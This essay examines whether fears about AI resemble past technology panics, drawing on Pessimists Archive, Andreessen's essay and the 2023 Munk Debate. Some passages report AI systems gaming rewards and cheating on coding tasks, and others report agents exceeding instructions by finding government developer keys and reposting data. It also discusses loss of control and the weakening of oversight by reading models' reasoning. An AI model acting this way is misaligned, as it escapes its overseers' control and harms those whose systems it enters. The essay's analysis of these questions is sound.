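# Is AI different in kind from the technologies people once feared? Replies to the Pessimists Archive argument

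## What is the argument from past panics, and how did the reply to it arise?

The argument from past panics is that fears about artificial intelligence are probably mistaken because fears about earlier technologies were. Its best-known form relies on Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper cuttings, and on two uses of it in June 2023, in an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen and in a public debate in Toronto. Critics mostly accept that the cuttings are genuine but doubt that they can show whether AI is safe.

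### The archive

Pessimists Archive is a website, newsletter and podcast about the hostile reception of things that later became ordinary. Louis Anslow founded it and writes most of its articles. A guest essayist in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, found copies on Pessimists Archive of the original articles about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, with the alarmist lines highlighted in yellow. The essayist thought them all amusing in hindsight. Anslow has also written about the campaigns against the Walkman, beepers and artificial ice. Parents, schools and lawmakers opposed beepers, and established businesses attacked artificial ice as unnatural.

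The archive's dated items are more mixed than its reputation suggests. In 1912 fake photographs of the US president led to calls for regulation of photo editing. In 1976 the use of a computer in a mathematical proof led mathematicians to argue about what a proof is. On 20 January 1987 the *Bismarck Tribune*, in North Dakota, ran the headline "Students flee field as computer 'fad fades'".

A cutting supports the argument from past panics only if it predicted serious harm that didn't come. In the last example, the newspaper underestimated computers, so anyone who drew a lesson from it would expect more from AI rather than less. The 1912 case doesn't support the argument either, because the forged pictures existed and were a real problem.

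### From cuttings to a prediction

Forecasters often predict a new case by comparing it with a group of past cases, called a reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that group. If people had raised the alarm about a hundred technologies and two had done the predicted damage, the base rate would be 2 percent. A forecaster who knew nothing else about the next technology would start from that figure.

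Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have greeted most important new technologies with alarm.
2. That alarm nearly always turned out to be mistaken or exaggerated.
3. AI is a new technology of the same sort.
4. So the present alarm about AI is probably mistaken or exaggerated.

The argument's conclusion is only probable, because the history of radio can't prove that AI is harmless, and careful defenders don't claim otherwise. If the premises hold, the history supports a low starting estimate of the risk from AI, and it is then up to people who are worried to argue for a higher one.

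A moral panic is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the danger. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs would count. Andreessen's essay also deals with smaller fears about AI, concerning jobs, inequality and misinformation, and the historical record may be a better guide to some of these than to others.

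The term "moral panic" implies that the alarm was unwarranted. Historians can apply it to the alarm over an earlier invention once they know how little harm the invention did. Calling the alarm over AI a moral panic in 2023 meant asserting line 4 of the argument, which needed independent support.

### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen, a venture capitalist who made his name with an early web browser, published his essay on 6 June 2023. A week earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures, including the heads of several leading AI companies, had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen was arguing against regulation as much as against alarm about AI. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he told the technology writer Ben Thompson he wrote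 the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) claimed that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the Internet, had set off a moral panic. He credited Pessimists Archive with documenting these episodes and wrote that "their history makes the pattern vividly clear". He added that AI itself had caused a panic before, and linked to Anslow's article on the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

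Andreessen then made a concession that people who quote the passage tend to leave out. He granted that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes", often the same technologies that did enormous good, and that a moral panic therefore doesn't show there is nothing to worry about. He complained that panic inflates a possibly legitimate concern until nobody can think about it clearly. Read literally, his position is that public alarm is poor evidence of danger, so the case itself has to be examined. That is much weaker than claiming that public alarm is evidence of safety.

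He made a substantial argument about jobs. He went through the outsourcing panic of the 2000s and the automation panic of the 2010s, and pointed out that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He expected the pattern to continue because machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates work. The economics can be disputed, but a past record and a mechanism together are a reasonable basis for a forecast.

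For extinction, the corresponding mechanism is human control. Andreessen wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He said that it has no goals or wants because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He called the idea that it might decide to kill people a category error. These claims support line 3 of the argument, the premise that AI belongs in the same group as electric light and radio. If they are right, the archive is relevant to the fear of extinction. But AI systems that can pursue goals in ways their owners fail to control would lack the most important similarity to those earlier technologies, whether or not they are alive.

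Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen portrayed AI as not much like any other technology. He thought it quite possibly the most important thing civilisation has ever created, probably beyond electricity and microchips, and highly likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". A writer who believes that has good reason to be careful with precedents drawn from the automobile, so there is some tension between his two positions. They are not strictly inconsistent, though, because electricity also had unprecedented effects and stayed under human control. Andreessen did not dismiss every fear, and he agreed outright that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

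The essayist Alan Jacobs annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay. He asked in the margin beside the Pessimists Archive passage whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive. In another note, he wrote that he saw no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he thought Andreessen had given no good reason to hold that view.

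### Endorsements

Two other well-known people appear beside Andreessen on the archive's endorsements page, and their endorsements carry different weight in this dispute. The psychologist Steven Pinker praised the archive as a history project, calling it "invaluable" for putting technology panics in historical perspective, in May 2019, four years before the argument over extinction reached the newspapers.

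Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, applied the argument from past panics to AI in November 2023. Ng recommended the Pessimists Archive site for its clippings about electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio, and wondered whether statements about human extinction would feature there once the current alarm had died down. Ng also described the contents as alarm over "many beneficial innovations". That description is accurate, but it weakens the argument, because a collection of beneficial innovations cannot show how often innovations are beneficial. This problem is called survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a hidden selection.

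### The Munk Debate

The clearest direct exchange took place on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so there were leading experts on both sides.

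LeCun cited past fears of new technology more than once. He said that Socrates feared writing would ruin people's memories, and that the Catholic Church feared for its dogma when the printing press arrived. The Ottoman Empire banned the press, and some historians think the ban hastened the empire's decline. Of these examples, only the Ottoman ban suggests that heeding a false alarm can do harm.

Bengio answered that AI has no precedent, because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same thing about computers fifty years earlier. He cited Pessimists Archive and gave the example of early trains, whose passengers supposedly would not be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

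LeCun's reply is neat but incomplete. Even if people made the claim about computers in the 1970s, it could still be true. Bengio had not said that computers would be improving themselves by some date that had since passed. The train example concerns a different fear, which a single journey could settle. LeCun would have needed to show either that self-improvement won't happen or that people would stay in charge if it did.

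He did argue for the second of these elsewhere in the debate. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, reports that the opponents of the motion compared AI with the turbojet, which engineers made reliable over decades. They proposed building AI around fixed objectives and safety constraints, and testing it at each stage before going further. Mitchell drew on a separate history, the failed predictions of superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s. The people who made those predictions overestimated what AI could do, so it would be a mistake to group them with people who overestimated what trains or jazz would do to society. The proposers answered that people had gone on to work with their brains after machines overtook human muscle, but that superhuman AI would leave them no similar alternative.

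The vote is less informative than people on either side have claimed. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the moderator tried a show of hands, provisionally called the result a draw, and told ticket-holders to expect a ballot by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports the official result as a three-point swing and a win for the opponents, which puts the final vote at about 64 to 36. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a four-point gain.

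The swing was a net figure, so it doesn't support the statement in a Munk Debates notice (2023) that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. People may have switched in both directions. If 9 percent of each camp had switched sides, the majority would have lost six points and gained three, which would have produced the same official result even though neither team was more persuasive. The people who answered an email may also have differed from the people in the hall. In any case, the audience was voting on the motion, so the figures can't show what anyone thought of the archive.

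### What Anslow thinks now

Anslow still draws the parallel. In October 2026, Pessimists Archive published an article by Anslow about the 1976 computer proof and the quarrel it caused. The teaser ended with a question about whether this reminded readers of anything, presumably a reference to AI's recent work in mathematics.

But Anslow doesn't treat every worry about AI as a repeat of past panics like the one over the Walkman. In *The only AI fear to take seriously*, an undated announcement for the Rational Optimist Society, McBride introduces an interview with Anslow about the panics over coffee and chess, a "Frankenstein fallacy", and how to predict a technology's real risks more accurately. McBride also promises the one AI fear that deserves serious consideration, but doesn't name it in the announcement. This is a significant concession from the archive's founder. If one fear about AI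 deserves serious consideration, then the record of past panics can't be enough to dismiss a fear about AI, and something else has to separate the serious one from the rest.

### Two ways to reply

Critics have answered the argument in two quite different ways, and much of the confusion in the dispute comes from running them together.

Some critics reject the comparison. They may deny line 3, arguing that a system that acts on its own, works across every field and outcompetes people is a different kind of thing from a bicycle. Or they may doubt line 2, arguing that the archive collects only the alarms that proved false. Either way, they hold that the low base rate is the wrong starting point.

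Others say that the rule may have a disastrous exception. These critics can accept all four lines, including the conclusion that the alarm about AI is probably mistaken, and still object to using that conclusion to dismiss precautions. How much precaution makes sense depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. A rule that is right 99 times in 100 is good enough if the exception does as little harm as a bad radio programme, but not if it is extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the rule.

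Defenders of the argument from past panics have a fair answer to this. Andreessen complained that the people warning of extinction had no testable hypothesis and fell back on "You can't prove it won't happen!" Someone could have said that about the printing press, and LeCun's Ottoman example illustrates the harm of giving in to such fears. So the appeal to a disastrous exception needs some reason to suspect AI in particular, or else it would justify precautions against every invention anyone has feared. In practice, the reason its supporters give is that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies.

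## In what ways is AI said to differ in kind, and has that been said before?

Claims that AI differs in kind from the bicycle and the radio mostly concern its agency, generality, or capacity to outcompete people. They describe different ways people could lose control, and events in 2026 support some of these claims better than others. People have made similar claims about machines since the 1860s, and the archive's writers treat that history as a reason to doubt the claims about AI.

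### Agency

A radio can mislead its listeners or electrocute its owner, but it does nothing until somebody broadcasts or switches it on. The remedy is to stop the broadcaster or unplug the set. Agentic AI takes a goal from its user and chooses the many steps toward it, possibly including some the user would have forbidden. A system that is good at this may also infer that it will get further if nobody interrupts it. People could lose control of it this way even if it is neither malicious nor conscious.

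*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that with AI the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". This comparison is compatible with the archive's point about earlier fears, most of which did turn out to be unfounded.

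Clark also gave an example from 2016. He and his colleagues at OpenAI were training an agent to play a boat-racing video game, with a high score as its goal. The agent steered to the middle of the course, ran over a high-scoring barrel, bounced off some walls, caught fire and went round again, and it never finished the race. Clark said this happens because developers grow these systems more than they build them, so they get behaviour that nobody designed. He added that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is self-aware. Andreessen's remark that AI is no more alive than a toaster therefore doesn't rebut it.

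Some replies to Andreessen in 2023 pointed out that Chernobyl's engineers hadn't wanted a meltdown. That is a fair answer to the idea that owning a machine guarantees control of it. But it is an odd argument for AI being different in kind, because a reactor is exactly the sort of machine Andreessen had in mind, whereas a reactor that looked for ways around its operators would be new.

Something slightly like that happened in the summer of 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told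 to. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The company paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing the incidents.

It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The earlier one followed a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents were involved. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that the agents had kept to a rule against manipulating people but had taken other actions outside their task, against the spirit of their training.

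No radio ever did anything of the sort, and the incidents are hard to square with the claim that people control AI "like any other technology". They are still a long way from a system that resists being switched off. The agents overstepped in the course of work that people had given them, and OpenAI could halt its training within hours. (Halting a training run is easier than recalling an agent that has already got into somebody else's computers, so the pause is only modest reassurance.)

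Agents also still need a lot of help. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An agent that gets stuck partway through such a task is in no position to escape human control. But agents finished many of these long tasks without help, and people can't count on agents continuing to need it.

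### Generality

General AI is AI that can do many unrelated kinds of intellectual work. The trouble a single-purpose machine causes mostly stays in one field. Weavers who lost their work to the power loom could look for jobs that looms couldn't do, but general AI might also take a displaced worker's next job. Generality also makes agency more dangerous. A system that can only guess passwords fails when the password is strong, but one that can also write a convincing email may get the owner to reveal the password.

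Electricity is also general, in the sense that it has many uses. *AI as Normal Technology*, the main essay on the other side of this dispute, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 and written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It counts electricity and the internet as "normal" despite their enormous effects, so having many uses can't be what sets AI apart. The claim that AI differs in kind has to be about its abilities, since editors and surgeons still do the thinking in newsrooms and operating theatres powered by electricity.

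The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, rests nearly the whole dispute on whether AI can come to do everything a person can do, only better. If it can, theahura argues, it is unlike any earlier technology, and questions about its goals or consciousness are beside the point. theahura also suggests how AI could get there: companies could pay people to record themselves doing a task and add the recordings to the next round of training. Anyone who thinks some human ability is out of reach now has to explain why.

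That seems right about the burden of proof. But it is hasty to add that it is almost a tautology that no jobs would be left. A person can keep a job that a machine does better if the machine's time is worth more elsewhere, which economists call comparative advantage. And mass unemployment would be bad, but it is a different problem from losing control.

The threshold for that danger may be lower. Pachocki argued that AI needn't match every human ability to be very dangerous, and that "it just needs to surpass enough of them". He gave the example of hacking, writing that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, so agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure without having bodies. If he is right, waiting for fully general AI before worrying would be a mistake. Generality would also matter less than theahura thinks, since agency and one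 or two dangerous skills could be enough.

Most of the 2026 evidence of AI's breadth comes from AI research itself. Fortune reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams stopped holding troubleshooting sessions because agents now do much of that work. High-level research planning was still a minimal share of what researchers handed over. These are OpenAI's figures about its own product, and they concern work done at a computer. They show AI taking over many kinds of task within one profession, which a loom could not do, but theahura's argument requires more than that.

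### Outcompeting people

People could also lose control without any system disobeying them. Suppose one firm has managers check every decision its AI makes, and a rival doesn't. If the AI is good enough, the rival is faster and cheaper, and the careful firm has to copy it or shrink. Every firm might regret the result, but none could reverse it alone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this argument about civilisations in 2023. He expected those in which humans play a secondary role to outperform those that insist on human control. Competition favours faster bicycles too, but a person still steers them.

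Chess does not fit this view easily. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that chess is very competitive and computers are vastly better at it than people, yet they show no sign of taking over the world championship. He thought Buterin's argument was partly true but applied more narrowly than it seemed to.

The championship stays human because its organisers keep computers out and the public wants to watch people play. Few customers care whether a person does their accounts, and no general can count on the enemy to fight without computers. So Nielsen's example shows that being better isn't enough for machines to take control. It also suggests that to keep control, people need an agreement to exclude the machines and some way of enforcing it.

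By that standard, the signs from 2026 are mixed. Condon quoted President Trump saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China. Pachocki's essay is more revealing because he described the pressure from inside. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he stressed that he was not recommending a great acceleration as the right collective choice. Nielsen had already remarked in 2023 that anyone who justifies such work by asking what happens if China gets there first has given up a lot of agency.

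However, OpenAI did stop twice in three months, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. This is still competition between people, and arms races are old. A race that people can win only by giving up the important decisions would be new, but OpenAI says its staff still make those decisions.

### The case for "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, but they don't claim that it is harmless or minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) compares AI's likely effect to that of the industrial revolution.

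They argue that for an invention to affect the world, a laboratory result has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which takes much longer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still held that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. If so, there is time to notice problems and adapt, as there was with electricity.

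This is a serious case for continuity, but it gives little reason to dismiss fears of AI by comparing them to fears of the Walkman. The industrial revolution did a great deal of harm as well as good. The argument about slow adoption also works best for approved uses. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but an AI agent could break into its records before then. Kapoor and colleagues respond by calling for a broad set of defences, centred on society's resilience, with the training of well-behaved AI as only one part.

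Narayanan also said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. Bengio relied on the same possibility at the Munk Debate. Clark said in October 2025 that AI was not yet improving itself but was improving "bits of the next AI". Eleven months later Pachocki wrote that, based on internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes the prospect seriously but isn't very worried about it, partly because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

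The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. The description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, presents a choice between AI as an "alien mind" and AI as close enough to past revolutions that they provide a road map. Narayanan thinks past revolutions are a good guide until a particular thing happens. The two camps still dispute how likely that is and how abrupt it would be.

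### Butler, Wiener and Samuel

At the Munk Debate, LeCun objected that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. Pessimists Archive has an older and better example. In the 1860s the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would out-evolve people and rule them. According to the archive, the mathematician Norbert Wiener took up the theme in a speech in late 1959, published in early 1960. Wiener noted that Butler's prediction had not come true, but said things were now different because machines had advanced so far and so fast. He argued that people want their slaves to be both clever and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

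Newspapers presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler. Arthur Samuel, a computer expert at IBM, replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The archive's article ends by saying that neither Butler's nor Wiener's prophecy came true, then adds with heavy irony that this time, like last time, it is different.

One can defend Wiener by pointing out that his warning was conditional. He wrote that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer "if the machines become more and more efficient" and work at a higher and higher psychological level. For decades after 1960 no computer came close to general intelligence, so those decades provide no evidence of what happens when one does, and they don't show that Wiener was wrong.

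The defence is sound but incomplete, because it understates Wiener's error. He thought rapid progress had already made his own time different from Butler's, and on any reading he was decades early. His mistake is a reason for caution about inferring from today's rapid progress that the danger is close. Some of his warnings were also about nearer machines. In a 1949 article that the *New York Times* commissioned but never ran, he predicted that factories with almost no employees would cause mass unemployment, but most factories still have employees.

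Wiener's prediction in the same article that machines would do what people ask of them, and not what people ought to ask, has held up much better. Clark's burning boat did that. Samuel's retort was literally true of the boat, since everything it did followed from the score its trainers had put in. But the trainers hadn't foreseen what the boat would do, and the retort was reassuring only if they could.

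A reader who commented on the archive's article argued that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard it would be to build human-level AI, and that nobody had been close until now. Wiener also thought his own generation was the first to come close, but his condition is easier to check today. The agents of 2026 plan, use computers and exceed their instructions, which no machine did in 1960. Part of his condition has therefore been met, but whether the catastrophe follows from it is still an open question.

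Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They point particularly to Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity" in which AI rapidly outgrows human intelligence, and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the discussion. Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns take over public debate about once a year, in familiar terms.

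People may accept an idea on thin evidence partly because it came from a novel, though that origin is not evidence that the idea is false. This is a reason to look more closely at incidents than at metaphors, and it applies to Clark's "creature" as much as to Vinge's Singularity.

### Ehrlich and the demand for a date

The archive also published *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023), which compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher best known for predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). World population has since risen from three and a half billion to over eight billion, and food production has grown faster. McKenzie added that taking such ideas seriously had terrible results, including forced sterilisation in India and China's one-child policy.

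That is a far more serious example of a harmful false alarm than LeCun's Ottoman printing ban, and people who favour precautions should take it seriously. But the comparison is weaker as a prediction about AI. Ehrlich was wrong because farmers and plant breeders responded to scarcity by producing more food. To apply the lesson to AI, McKenzie would need something that plays the same role.

McKenzie also asked by what date Yudkowsky will admit to being wrong if doom hasn't come, and answered that Yudkowsky never will. It is reasonable to ask forecasters what would count against them. But Yudkowsky's main claim, as McKenzie quotes it, is about what happens if someone builds "a superhumanly smart AI", so to give a date for doom he would first have to predict when someone will build one.

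Yudkowsky has come closer to naming a date than McKenzie acknowledges. McKenzie himself quotes a remark giving children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of surviving until kindergarten, which they would start in about 2028. If they do, the remark will look too pessimistic, but it won't be strictly false, because it allowed that they might survive.

McKenzie doubted that anyone was close to building a superintelligent system, which was easier to say in March 2023 than it is now. He also objected to Yudkowsky's comparison of fighting a rogue AI to a child playing against a chess engine, because chess is a bounded game that a computer can practise against itself millions of times. That objection is still reasonable, and it also limits what anyone can infer from Nielsen's chess example.

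### The charge that the prediction can't be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a more careful version of the complaint. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. They were responding to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that AI trained by current methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier and weaker systems, which they said the book doesn't offer. They didn't ask for proof from an existing superintelligence.

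Yudkowsky and Soares do list some bad behaviour by existing models, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answered that these cases are rare and look human, and so count against the theory of alien goals. Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum had two good replies. One was that a goal needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be frightening. The other was that some failures may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce one in a test, sceptics dismiss the test as artificial.

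This criticism doesn't fit well with McKenzie's. He treats predictions of doom as a class that keeps failing, but a prediction can fail only if somebody can test it. If Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody can test the theory, then years without a disaster aren't evidence against it, and the archive can't refute it. Their criticism applies much more to Yudkowsky's near-certainty than to the modest claim that people might lose control of AI.

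Barnett and colleagues give a reason to expect problems to be corrected, which McKenzie's comparison does not. Companies release a system, see what goes wrong and fix the next version, as engineers did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this stops working once an AI is strong enough to take over, so people get only one try. Barnett and colleagues doubt the line will be that sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others.

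The events of 2026 fit that forecast rather well. Agents overstepped, people noticed, and OpenAI stopped to add safeguards. Pachocki reported that the company's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But the forecast depends on people continuing to notice when agents overstep. OpenAI mainly checks how its models behave in new situations by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and Pachocki wrote that the company is less and less able to rely on this.

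## Are past panics the right comparison for AI?

Even if AI does belong with the earlier technologies, the archive suffers from survivorship bias, because it mostly collects warnings that turned out to be mistaken. LeCun's examples at the Munk Debate were of this kind: writing, the printing press and trains. People who thought airships too dangerous for mass transport were right, as were those who warned about certain pesticides and food additives, so nobody quotes them as examples of needless panic.

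Critics raised this objection in 2023, soon after the debate. They pointed out that the cuttings show only that people have often overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe, not that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies. Applying that pattern to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe, which is the conclusion the argument is supposed to support.

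The objection is sound, but it proves less than its supporters tend to think. A biased sample leaves the true rate of justified alarms unknown, but that rate could still be low. If a hundred alarms were false and a thorough search turned up three that were justified, the archive would be only slightly misleading. Apparently nobody has done this count. People worried about AI have asked for a dataset of past predictions of technological catastrophe that would record, among other things, whether the people building the technology shared the fear.

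Barnett and colleagues also make a better defence of the historical argument, which is that people repeatedly correct a technology's faults. Engines caught fire many times, for example, and engineers responded with firewalls and fire-suppression systems. If that is the usual pattern, the archive is full of safe technologies partly because people made them safe, and they could do the same with AI.

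The objection from Yudkowsky and Soares applies here too, since correction works only while people survive the failures. An early engine fire might at worst have burned down Chicago, and people elsewhere could still have built a better engine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares podcast interviews of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI. It finds that they disagree about whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks that people can't recover from. It classes this as a factual disagreement, and a longer list of old panics won't resolve it.

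### The coffee argument

In 2024 critics discussed a social-media thread about past panic over coffee, which implied that fear of AI would one day look just as silly. It is surprisingly hard to find a version of this argument that works.

People who cite the old panic over coffee might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They might mean that doomsday prophecies have a poor record, but nobody expected coffee to kill everyone. Or perhaps the example shows only that a warning can be wrong. That would refute someone who was completely certain of doom, but few people are.

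The coffee example is more promising if read as a reminder of other false alarms. Most people already know of many, such as the one over violent video games. But they also know about tobacco and leaded petrol, which did enormous harm while most people worried too little. To decide which examples should guide them, they would need to know whether false alarms are more common than neglected dangers.

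A danger that nobody warned about doesn't change the share of warnings that were false, but it does count against the idea that people are generally too fearful. Leaded petrol lowers that share and also counts against that idea, because public-health experts warned about it in the 1920s and companies still sold it for decades afterwards.

How much one case should change anyone's mind also depends on how the speaker found it. The fear of coffee would be a little evidence if the speaker had picked it at random from past fears, but it is almost none if they went looking for a silly one, because everybody knew that at least one existed. The fear of coffee also had some basis. One complaint was that coffee houses bred revolution, and people did use them to organise before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

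People who worry about AI sometimes argue in the same way, and some of the coffee argument's critics have admitted it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. He points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction. But experts have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Rutherford's mistake and the coffee panic are both good reasons to avoid certainty, but we can't get a probability from either.

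### Did anyone expect trains to end the world?

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a panel at the DealBook Summit in December 2024 that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world. If people had thought this, the archive would be directly relevant to the fear that AI will cause human extinction. Shortly afterwards, a writer on AI safety looked for such predictions and found almost none.

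Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains might injure the brain and cause sudden madness. Newspapers spread the idea, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. The experts in this panic were wrong, but none of them thought railway madness would wipe out humanity. New Yorkers' demand for buried electrical cables seems fairly reasonable, since it followed a series of fatal accidents, including the death of the lineman John Feeks in 1889 in full view of the street. The public has feared nuclear power much more than experts have, but the writer found no credible claim that civilian reactors would destroy the world.

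The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, did provoke an extinction claim. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already examined the possibility and agreed there was no danger.

The Y2K bug is harder to classify. Many people expected computers to fail when the year 2000 began. Little happened, but programmers had spent more than a decade fixing the problem. Yet many small businesses that had done nothing also had little trouble, so some of the alarm seems to have been excessive.

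In these cases, either members of the public feared the end of the world and experts reassured them, or the experts feared something much smaller. With AI, leading experts disagree about the risk of extinction. That is a significant difference, but the search for past cases was informal, and a historian might find cases it missed. The writer already thought the comparison ridiculous, chose the cases, and for electricity relied on web searches and a long exchange with an AI chatbot.

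At least one past fear, that of nanotechnology, is a closer parallel to AI. In the early 2000s, some advocates of nanotechnology warned that tiny self-copying machines might consume everything around them and leave only "grey goo". Around 2005, campaigners who expected the technology within about ten years wanted to restrict its development to a single international body. The technology never arrived because the physics and engineering were far too difficult. Some of the same people later warned about AI. Their record is a fair reason to doubt their predictions about timing, though AI has not stalled as nanotechnology did.

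### A century of predicted apocalypses

Sceptics can make a better historical case by leaving out the panics over bicycles and coffee and looking only at predictions that civilisation would end. Ben Landau-Taylor does this in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the first industrial revolution, or even after about 1860, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. The closest was some intellectuals' worry that the coal would run out. His finding also contradicts Guo, although he is himself sceptical of AI doom.

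The fear that civilisation would end became popular after the First World War, when politicians and writers across the West expected the next war to destroy it. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation. Later generations expected civilisation to end through radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter or global warming, and now through AI.

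Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop in a similar way. Intellectuals argue that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are often right. Some of them then claim, on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument. He thinks people who warn about AI make the same unjustified jump from "possible" to "soon", often using elaborate calculations whose inputs are guesses.

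This record is far more relevant than the archive's, but its predictions failed for different reasons. Paul Ehrlich's famines didn't happen. The interwar writers were right that another war would come and that aircraft would destroy cities, but wrong that civilisation would not survive it. (Landau-Taylor puts the deaths at about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same as in the Thirty Years' War.) Fears of nuclear winter were about what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving pollution, but he also notes that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s, so the warnings about it may look like false alarms partly because people acted on them.

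His account of how such fears spread also explains why people believe them, but people can believe a true thing for bad reasons. He accepts this. He grants that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, writes that "surely we are closer today than in 1918", and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits. He then judges that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to destroying civilisation, but he can't establish that claim about AI from the history.

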